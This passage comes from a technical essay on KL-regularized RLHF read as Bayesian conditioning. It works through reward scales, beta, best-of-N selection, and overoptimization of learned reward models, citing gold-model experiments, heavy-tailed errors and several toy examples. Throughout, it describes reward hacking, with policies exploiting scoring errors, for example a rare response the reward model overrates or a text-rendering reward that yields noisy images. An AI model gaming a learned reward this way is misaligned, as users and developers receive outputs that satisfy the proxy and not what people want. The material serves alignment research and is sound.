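Raw log-odds do not meet the condition, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence, not by its odds. The two scales can differ widely: B and C are 0.009 apart in the log-probability of winning but 2.31 apart in log-odds. Both scales describe the hypothesis that a response would win, but in this update the win is the evidence, and the hypotheses are that the response is A, B or C.

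Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 responses from the reference policy, about 900 are A, 90 are B and 10 are C. About 450 of the A's, 89 of the B's and all or nearly all of the C's win. A makes up 82% of the winners because the reference policy writes it so often.

The condition is easy to satisfy on paper because, as Levine (2018) notes in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, any reward with an upper limit becomes a valid log-probability once its maximum is subtracted. Applied to the log-odds with beta equal to 1, this yields an event that always follows C, follows B 9.9% of the time and follows A 0.1% of the time. Conditioning on that event would produce the tilt, but nobody has observed such an event, and it is not "the response wins", which B does 99% of the time. The log-odds tilt is easier to understand in terms of winning streaks. The odds p/(1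 − p) equal the average number of wins before the first loss, so the tilt weights A by 1, B by 99 and C by 999.

### What an exact posterior forces on the reward

According to Ortega, if the optimized policy is a posterior within one fixed joint distribution over contexts, responses and signals such as a judge's verdict, then the part of the reward that changes behaviour, divided by beta, must equal the pointwise mutual information between the response and the signal. In the example, the reference policy's overall chance of winning is 54.9%, so the pointwise mutual information between each response and a win is log(0.5/0.549) = −0.09 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.60 for C. An anchored contrastive retriever learns the same quantity for documents and queries.

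Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its value must give probabilities that sum to 1, which constrains the values. The factor must also be the same in both directions. Learning that a response won raises the probability that it was B from 9% to 16.2%, and learning that a response is B raises its probability of winning from 54.9% to 99%, both a factor of 1.80. Ortega also requires the value of a situation to depend only on what is known, not on the order in which it was learned. This ties the rewards for updating responses in the light of verdicts to the rewards for updating verdicts in the light of responses.

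The posterior does not determine the additive constant in the reward, or how much of the total is immediate reward and how much is the value of what comes later. In the example, the reference policy and the posterior together determine that B's reward is 0.68 × beta higher than A's, but not the absolute value of either reward.

The result limits the utility reading. In economics, people's utilities are usually separate from their beliefs, and someone may value C ten times as much as B for any reason. Ortega points out that under exact posterior updating the apparent payoffs consist of information, so the gap between B and C must equal beta times the log ratio of the probabilities of the signal. If a developer sets the gap by importance instead, the resulting policy has the form of a posterior but does not condition on the event. Ortega describes the assumptions as deliberately strong, and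 KL-regularized training does not meet them in general.

### Beta as a number of approvals

If the score is log p(good | y), then exp(score/beta) is p(good | y) raised to the power 1/beta. When 1/beta is a whole number, this is the probability that 1/beta independent judges all approve the response. The policy is therefore conditioned on one approval when beta is 1, and on ten approvals when beta is 0.1.

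| Score | Beta | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of winning | 1 | 0.045 | 0.450 | 0.505 |
| Log win probability | 1 | 0.820 | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| Win probability | 1 | 0.846 | 0.138 | 0.015 |
| Log-odds of winning | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Log win probability | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.883 | 0.107 |
| Win probability | 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.836 | 0.102 |

Requiring ten approvals in a row nearly eliminates A, which gets them once in 1,024 attempts. B gets them 90% of the time and C 99% of the time, but B still dominates because the reference policy writes it nine times as often as C. C would overtake B only if 243 approvals were required, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.004. With log-odds as the score, C overtakes B as soon as beta drops below 1.05, and at a beta of 0.1 the policy writes B less than once in a billion responses. Readers can therefore infer little from a reported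 beta about how hard a developer has optimized unless they also know the scale of the scores.

Using win probability or its logarithm as the reward gives similar policies here because all three win rates are fairly high. The policies differ on responses that almost never win. A response that never wins has a log win probability of minus infinity, so the posterior gives it zero probability at any beta. If the reward is the win probability itself and beta is 1, the same response gets 37% as much probability as one that always wins and is equally likely under the reference policy.

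The count of approvals depends on the assumption that the judges decide independently. That assumption can hold when A's 50% reflects differences in taste. But if the 50% is a verifier's estimate of the probability that a solution is correct, ten careful checkers would all return the same verdict, so the right factor for A would still be 0.5. Lowering beta to 0.1 would count the same evidence ten times.

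Ortega and Braun connect 1/beta with the length of a search. Someone draws options at random and keeps the best so far. In their example the options are numbers from 1 to 10 and each draw costs 0.02, and the best point to stop is after about 35 draws. Their formula for the best of N draws also gives an exact link to conditioning. If no two responses have the same score, the chance that the best of N is y is proportional to ref(y) multiplied by y's percentile to the power N − 1, where the percentile is the share of reference responses that y outscores. This is a tilt with the log percentile as the score and 1/beta equal to N − 1. Best-of-N selection therefore amounts to conditioning the reference policy on beating N − 1 random rivals. (The formula is exact for continuous scores.)

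### Conditioning on success when luck is involved

A reward model scores a finished response, so no chance event comes between the response and its score. But when an agent searches the web or runs programs, the same action can turn out well or badly.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 6 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble's expected reward is 5, so the sure 6 is better. Now tilt the distribution over whole trajectories, coin toss included, with beta equal to 1. An action's weight is the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. For the gamble, the logarithm of this average is

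log(0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(10)) = 9.3.

The tilt therefore weights the gamble as if it were worth 9.3. If the agent was equally likely to take either option beforehand, it will now gamble 96% of the time. Levine attributes this optimism to conditioning on success, which changes the probabilities of outcomes in the environment as well as those of the agent's actions, as if the agent had some control over the coin.

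Whether this is an error depends on what the rewards mean. Levine's model sets the probability of success at a step equal to exp(reward), so rewards must be at or below zero. Subtracting 10 from every reward meets that condition and gives success probabilities of 100% after the gamble pays off, 1.8% after the sure option and 0.005% after the gamble fails. Overall, the gamble leads to success about half the time. If success is a real event with those probabilities, and nothing else matters, an agent should gamble. But if the original rewards are utilities, it should take the sure option, which has a utility of 6 compared with an expected utility of 5 for the gamble.

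Levine avoids the problem by holding the environment's dynamics fixed and letting only the policy's action probabilities depart from the prior. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, and the gamble is worth 5 again. With beta equal to 1, the agent takes the sure option 73% of the time. Ortega and Braun reach the same result by giving actions and chance events separate temperatures. An infinite temperature for chance events leaves their probabilities unchanged, while a positive, finite one produces optimism. A negative temperature produces pessimism, as if the environment were an opponent. At a temperature of −1, the gamble would be worth 0.69.

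In recent work on agents, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve commercial language models whose weights they could not change. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, they treat the model's usual behaviour as the prior and sample directly from the posterior. Their method starts 15 attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, a small value network estimates how promising each attempt is, and the method drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. At the end, it keeps the attempt with the highest reward.

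The new method did better than the best of 15 separate attempts in nine of ten comparisons on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. On the science tasks, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.090 with one attempt, 0.533 with the best of 15 and 0.597 with the new method. The exception was GPT-5.1 on the crafting tasks, where the average fell from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value network had too little variety to learn from in this case and discarded some good attempts.

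They include the environment's dynamics in the prior, so their target distribution favours lucky outcomes. This does little harm in a simulator, because the program picks the winning attempt after the random outcomes have occurred. It would matter if the 15 attempts were real, irreversible purchases, or if a developer trained a policy to imitate the winners. The value network is less optimistic than the theory requires, because Hwang and colleagues train it on the plain total reward of individual runs. It would therefore estimate the gamble's value at 5.

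### Should a language model's answers be random?

Korbak and colleagues begin their argument for the Bayesian interpretation with the case without a KL penalty. The policy then maximizes its average score, which cannot exceed the highest score of any single response, so if one response scores highest, the best policy always gives that response. They call this distribution collapse and attribute it to the objective, not the scores. They would not want a language model that produces only the top-scoring text, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. A model that keeps a full distribution can express uncertainty, and in translation and question answering, combining many samples often gives better results than taking the single most probable output.

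In a well-known 2021 example, Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a language model with 1 if its text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as possible, even though one mention was enough and many different texts would have qualified. Conditioning the original model on the word would instead have produced ordinary texts that mention Paris, with the same relative frequencies as before.

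In the example, the objective allowed the repetition but did not require it, which is a weaker fault than the general argument suggests. Dymetman points out that with a reward of 0 or 1, every policy that always succeeds has the same expected reward, whether it produces one sentence or many different ones.

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Bradley-Terry formula to RLHF, replied that the best action is not random, and that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs. If people want ten different answers, he argued, the reward should depend on how much each answer differs from the previous ones. He considers staying close to text from the web a poor substitute for asking for variety. He values the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes, so that the reward model can keep up.

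Under the utility reading, Christiano is right about the mathematics. If utility is the chance of winning, a policy that always gives C wins 99.9% of the time, while the reference policy conditioned on one approval wins 59%. The recommendation to always give C depends on C's score being correct, and the reason for caution is that the score may be wrong.

Evan Hubinger disagrees with Christiano and considers it very important that RLHF correspond to conditioning the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text that people can ask about particular situations, and calls the idea that RLHF merely conditions this predictor the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. A smaller penalty means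 a stronger update, and with no penalty the update is infinitely strong. Hubinger also argued that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether an answer to a hard question is true. In that case, staying close to existing data protects against training on bad feedback, and is a principled aim for a system that is supposed to predict the world.

But a KL penalty alone does not guarantee the conditioned predictor Hubinger wants. The optimized policy conditions on approval only if the score divided by beta is the log-probability of approval. With raw Bradley-Terry scores, it conditions on the artificial event described earlier, in which B almost always fails. Developers who want a conditioned predictor have to choose the score and beta to match a stated event.

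Korbak has suggested that the disagreement is about what a language model is for. Someone who wants a model of a distribution over texts has reason to value randomness for its own sake, but someone who wants a decision-maker does not. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between modelling and inference is useful for either purpose. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means training a network to match it or drawing samples from it. A chatbot might swear because its target distribution is wrong or because it approximates the right one poorly.

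Jacob Hilton objected on practical grounds that when training changes a policy only a little, any method that raises the reward while controlling the amount of change should work. PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, already limits the size of each update, so developers could remove the KL term from the reward with suitable tuning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that large projects have since done so. In 2025, Hu and colleagues improved reasoning with PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues also dropped the penalty and argued that a large departure from the original model is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

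Limiting the size of each update does not determine how far the policy ends up from the original model, so a policy trained with only this limit need not resemble a tilt of that model. Code that includes a KL penalty may not implement the objective either. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that several ways of writing the penalty as a loss do not produce the intended gradient on average.

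These results weaken one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. They argued that divergence minimization must explain the success of RLHF, because it works without RL, whereas RL degenerates without it. Models trained without a penalty have since made large gains in accuracy. But *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that such models get worse at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and lose some of their earlier abilities. The prediction of lost variety has held up better than the prediction of general degeneration.

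Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain this relation, but the tilt does predict it in a simple case. If scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average score by s²/beta and gives a KL divergence of s²/(2 × beta²). The gain is therefore s × √(2 × KL). However, this result describes a series of fully optimized policies with decreasing beta, not the successive stages of a single training run.

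### Training towards the posterior

The posterior is easiest to describe when an automatic checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. The tilt multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/beta), which adds 1/beta to the log-odds that an answer is correct. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a beta of 0.167 raises this to 99%. Correct answers keep their proportions relative to each other. The tilted policy is the posterior over answers given a pass from an examiner who passes every correct answer and a fraction exp(−1/beta) of the incorrect ones. As beta approaches zero, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct.

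In theory, a small beta should remove wrong answers and preserve the variety of right ones, but developers often see variety shrink. Dymetman argues that this happens because real networks cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training selects among imperfect policies, and at small beta the selection depends almost entirely on accuracy.

In a toy example, the first three of five possible answers are correct, and the filtered model gives them with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The second policy's accuracy is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.78 higher, so it has the higher objective whenever beta is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Lowering beta can therefore move the trained policy further from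 the filtered model, even though it brings the target closer.

KL-regularized training minimizes the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target). This penalizes a policy only slightly for missing half of the correct answers, but it is infinite if the policy puts any probability on an answer the target excludes. The filtered model excludes every wrong answer, and language models give almost every text some small probability, so developers cannot use the filtered model as a target for the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), is finite here and penalizes omissions heavily. The two directions have different minima only when the network can't match the target exactly.

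Changing the target without changing the divergence may therefore not be enough. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this criticism of FlowRL, which constructs an explicit energy-based target but still minimizes the reverse KL because sampling from the target is too difficult. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) train towards the filtered model with a family of divergences that ranges from one direction of the KL to the other. This lets a developer trade accuracy on single attempts against variety. On theorems in the proof language Lean, their method reached the best available combinations of accuracy and variety, and it solved more theorems over many attempts than any earlier method they compared.

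*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to concentrate, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. To remove that pressure, the paper divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the rewards were win probabilities, A, B and C would get 20%, 40% and 40% of responses, and A's share would be the same however confident the developer was that B is better. This is an energy reading with a different rule for turning scores into frequencies.

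*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the reference policy is reasonably capable, with some loss of training accuracy, but that it can hold back a model that starts out weak.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training without any reference policy can also target a posterior, namely the current policy conditioned on its own success. If the policy succeeds with probability ρ, conditioning on success divides the probability of each correct answer by ρ, so the KL divergence from the conditioned policy to the current one is −log ρ. Minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing the log-probability of success.

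Ordinary RL maximizes ρ instead. On a single prompt, both objectives push the policy in the same direction. Across prompts they differ, because the gradient of log ρ is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ. Using log ρ therefore multiplies the ordinary RL gradient by 100 on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time, but only by 2 on one it solves half the time. Which objective is better depends on what you value. ρ is the right one if you want as many correct answers as possible, while log ρ gives more weight to problems the model almost never solves.

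An ideal update preserves the proportions among correct answers, but real updates rely on random samples. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers half the time each, and a developer repeatedly refits it to ten of its own responses. The first refit is equally likely to favour either answer, so the expected proportions stay at one half. But most samples don't split five to five, so the expected entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.64. Over many rounds, one answer tends to disappear. Huang and colleagues prove, under a condition on the shape of the entropy, that this kind of noise lowers expected entropy even though it favours no answer on average. They also observed the decline after reversing the sign of the reward, which makes the model avoid its most frequent answers. They propose a penalty that limits only the drift among correct answers, so the policy can still become more accurate.

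The method of Luo and colleagues uses no score. They collect responses with written comments, such as "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", and train a model to produce the response given the prompt and the comment. This ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimizes the forward KL to the posterior given the comment. At test time, the user supplies the comment they would like the response to earn. In a second stage, the researchers generate responses from the model conditioned on positive comments, collect new feedback on those responses and train the model again. In pilot experiments, the method matched or exceeded standard methods that use numerical rewards. It can also keep distinctions that a single score loses. For example, a judge might give 0.8 both to a correct but redundant response and to a compact one full of typing errors.

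A policy can also be tilted toward low-scoring responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) does this to address failures too rare for ordinary training to find. RL directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply the current policy by the exponential of the negative score, which makes bad responses common, and train a second model to sample from this distribution. They use the forward KL so that the second model covers many kinds of failure. The main model then trains on its usual reward and also learns to make the sampled failures less likely.

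They tested this on a small language model that completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Standard RL reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it and reached a much lower final level with the same total number of samples. The two methods had nearly the same average reward, because outcomes that rare contribute almost nothing to an average unless their scores are extremely low.

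## Why does optimizing a learned score go wrong, and what does each reading explain?

The formulas in the previous section treat every score as correct, but learned scores contain errors. Optimization favours responses whose scores are too high as well as responses that are good. Overoptimization means raising the learned score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

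### The gold-model experiments

Observing overoptimization requires measuring true quality throughout training, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

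They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

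As proxies grew larger, b fell smoothly, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same point. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

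Some of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on noise. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the gold score, a response 2 units above average on the proxy can be expected to be only 1 unit above average on the gold score. This noise slows the gains in gold score but can't reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

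### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

They derive it from a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The KL budget caps the gain at s × √(2K), the same expression the tilt gave for normally distributed scores. The data impose a separate cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nobody can do better than pick the best of them. The reward of that best response is on average at most s × √(2 log(2M)) above the mean. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

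In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the N at which best-of-N selection gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but the evidence for the square root of log M over plain log M is weaker. Log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. With clean labels, their tests favoured the square root of log M for the two larger proxies.

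They also replaced best-of-N with the exponential tilt, by reweighting each pool of 8,192 responses according to exp(score/beta). The square-root law fitted about as well. With clean labels, it explained 97 to 99% of the variation. This test involved no policy training and could include only responses already in the pool. A response that the reference policy writes once in a million times would appear in fewer than 1% of such pools.

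The theory predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected reward given all the comparisons, so a response that appears in no comparison gets an average score. Optimizing this ideal proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a proxy that gives some responses high scores the data do not support.

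### Three diagnoses

Suppose the running example has another response, E, which the reference policy generates once in a million times. No judge has rated anything like it, and judges would always prefer the reference answer, but the reward model gives E a score of 20.

Under the probability reading, a score of 20 is an extremely overconfident forecast. It implies that E would lose about two comparisons in a billion, which no preference dataset could establish. A classifier returns a number even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. If this diagnosis is right, errors should grow as responses become less familiar, and E's score should fall once the training data include verdicts on responses like it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They compared a reward model's rankings with a gold model's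 using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On new prompts, tau was 0.705 when the responses came from language models represented in the training data and 0.587 when they came from other models. On the second prediction, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage.

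Under the energy reading, the model has assigned low energy to a region without data. Training on comparisons raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, but it constrains E's score only through the features E shares with those responses. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the policy's own samples serve as the rejected responses, so training would lower E's score if the policy began to produce it. Developers of language models usually fix the reward model before they train the policy, so this correction doesn't happen. The rerankers that gave high scores to irrelevant documents may have failed for a similar reason, if their training included too few random negatives.

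Both diagnoses are reasons to collect labels on the policy's outputs, but they differ on how much the size of an error matters. As forecasts, scores of 10 and 20 are almost equally wrong about E, since both put its chance of winning above 99.99%. As energies, they differ by a factor of 22,000 in how often E should occur. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to image generators. If two images are equally likely under the reference policy, the tilted policy produces the one with the higher proxy score exp(score difference/beta) times as often as the other, even if it is worse.

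Under the utility reading, optimization goes wrong because the score measures the wrong goal, which can happen even if every forecast is right. If E were instead a persuasive falsehood that judges really did prefer, more comparisons would confirm its high score. In an example from He and colleagues, an image generator rewarded for legible text learned to produce noisy images with blurred backgrounds. A more accurate text detector would not have helped, because the reward ignored everything except the text. The scale can also be wrong when the order is right. The earlier mixture of C and A had a higher average log-odds than B but won less often, although the model had scored all three responses correctly. According to Aouad and colleagues, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that optimizing a misspecified objective over a large set of outcomes leads to catastrophe with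 high probability.

Showing E to the judges would help tell these cases apart. If they reject it, the model predicted their choice wrongly, and if they choose it but it harms users, the comparisons measured the wrong thing. Experiments with gold models can't reveal the second problem because the gold score defines quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want.

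### One response in a million

The damage from E depends on which function of the score the developer optimizes. With raw log-odds and beta equal to 1, E's weight in the tilt is 0.000001 × exp(20) = 485. The other three responses have a combined weight of 19.8, so E makes up 96% of the policy's output.

The table compares this with the tilt based on the log win probability. The real win rates count E as a certain loss.

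| Beta | E's share, log-odds | Real win rate, log-odds | E's share, log win probability | Real win rate, log win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 77% | 0.0001% | 57% |
| 1 | 96% | 4% | 0.0002% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 69% | 31% |

When log-odds are the score being optimized, their average rises throughout, but the real win rate rises and then falls, much like the gold score of Gao and colleagues. The win rate is 55% under the reference policy, peaks at about 80% when beta is near 1.7, and has collapsed by the time beta falls to 1.

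The log win probability is the utility that Wang and colleagues derive for Bradley-Terry rewards. With this score and beta equal to 1, the tilt is the posterior given a good response, so

posterior(y) / ref(y) = p(good | y) / p(good) ≤ 1 / p(good),

because p(good | y) cannot exceed 1. The reference policy's overall chance of a good response is 54.9%, so conditioning on success can make no response more than 1.82 times as likely as before. E therefore stays below two in a million, however high its score. The same bound applies to any class of responses, so if a trick that fools the reward model appears in 1% of reference responses, the posterior contains it at most 1.82% of the time.

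The bound is weak when success is rare. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in ten million attempts, but once in a million attempts it gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Conditioning on a pass then gives a wrong answer 91% of the time.

Lowering beta also loosens the bound. The policy is then conditioned on 1/beta independent approvals, and p(good) becomes the chance that a reference response gets all of them. With ten approvals, that chance is 9.2%, so a response can become at most 10.8 times as likely. C starts out 10,000 times as likely as E, but the reward model gives C a 99.9% chance of each approval and E almost exactly 100%. E overtakes C once 1/beta passes about 9,200, because 0.999 raised to that power is below 1/10,000. The choice between them then depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two of the reward model's forecasts,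 one of which is for a kind of response absent from its training data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can protect against such errors in general. They write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

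The proof raises the chance of a reward above a large threshold t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, because those rewards exceed t. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ and c is 10.

| Threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

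Rewards above the threshold average 1.5 times the threshold, so the gain is about 15 in both rows, while the KL divergence goes to zero. If the chance of exceeding x were exp(−x), the same construction would require about 10 units of KL at either threshold. In the heavy-tailed case, the average of exp(reward/beta) is infinite for every beta, so the exponential tilt cannot be normalized and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum.

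If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy has almost the same average utility, so the enormous reward comes entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together.

If error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as beta approaches zero. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of utility. For example, if only mediocre responses have large errors, selecting for extreme rewards finds mediocre responses with large positive errors instead of excellent responses.

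Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured the tails of the rewards, not of the errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

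Light tails limit how quickly an average can rise near the reference policy, but they don't rule out a response like E, because the tilt still concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as beta shrinks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall because error and utility were not independent. Policies that exploit errors may also activate features that make responses worse.

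The theorem does not apply to bounded scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the rise in the average to the square root of half the KL divergence, so the gain vanishes as the policy approaches the reference policy. The log win probability has no lower limit but cannot exceed zero, which also rules out a heavy upper tail. Neither property guarantees that the top score is correct, and E's win probability of 99.9999998% is well within bounds. Bounding can also do harm where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its developers clipped its profits and losses, it would have no reason to distinguish large losses from enormous ones. The bound also has to apply to each response's score. If a developer applies the sigmoid to the policy's average reward instead, a heavy-tailed error can bring the result close to its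 maximum with very little KL divergence.

Another option is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which averages powers of the ratio between the new and old probabilities and so penalizes making a rare response common more heavily. In the two rows above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 and 18.4, so this penalty grows as the threshold rises. As the order grows, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity that the posterior bound limits. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with attacks that searched for high-scoring tokens, higher-order penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

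### Why rereading the score cannot help best-of-N

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to them, such as the sigmoid or its logarithm, doesn't change which response is selected, unless rounding creates ties between very high scores. Gao and colleagues could therefore rescale their proxies' scores after the experiments without changing any best-of-N result. If E is among the candidates, best-of-N returns it whether the developer calls its score a probability, an energy or a utility.

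If the proxy had ranked all responses correctly, a larger N could only have raised the gold score in their best-of-N curves. The decline must therefore come from misranked responses, not from wrong gaps between scores. In reinforcement learning, either error could cause a decline. Transforming a score can also affect best-of-N if the developer adds up several scores, because it changes how a gain on one trades off against a loss on another.

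Best-of-N is protected because it can select E only if the reference policy produces it. Selection makes E at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so with 16 candidates E appears at most 16 times in a million. With a million candidates, it appears 63% of the time. The tails of the score distribution affect how fast the selected reward grows with N. For normally distributed scores, the highest of N grows roughly as the square root of log N, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.7. Zhang and colleagues show that it can grow as a higher power of log N when the tails are heavier. If that power is 2, the same increase in N raises the highest score about ninefold.

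*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that theory should judge reward models by a measure that respects this invariance. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) had found best-of-N suboptimal, but they measured the reward model by its squared error, which depends on the scale of the scores. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the model ranks two reference responses in the wrong order. They prove that, under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves an optimal win rate, although a large N still leads to reward hacking.

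E would hardly affect their measure, because it appears in only about two of every million random pairs. A reward model could therefore pass any ordinary accuracy test and still rank E first. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that penalizes a policy only for the probability it gives a response beyond M times the response's reference probability, where the developer chooses M. They prove that its performance does not decline as N grows. Unlike a transformation of the score, this variant uses how rarely the reference policy writes the response, which the score does not include.

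### Where extreme scores come from

Hong and colleagues trace extreme scores to the Bradley-Terry loss. If judges compared a pair of responses only once, no finite score gap minimizes the loss on that pair, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more and more weakly. The reward model's last layer computes each score from the hidden state, a vector that represents the response, and a vector of learned weights. The score is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

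The weight vector's length stayed near 1 during training, so the gap had to grow through the hidden states. The researchers found that the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses increased in both average and spread. They compare this to the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers, whose log-odds can keep growing after the predictions are correct. A model that has learned to represent preferences with long hidden states may also produce them for unfamiliar text, which then gets an extreme score that nothing in the text justifies.

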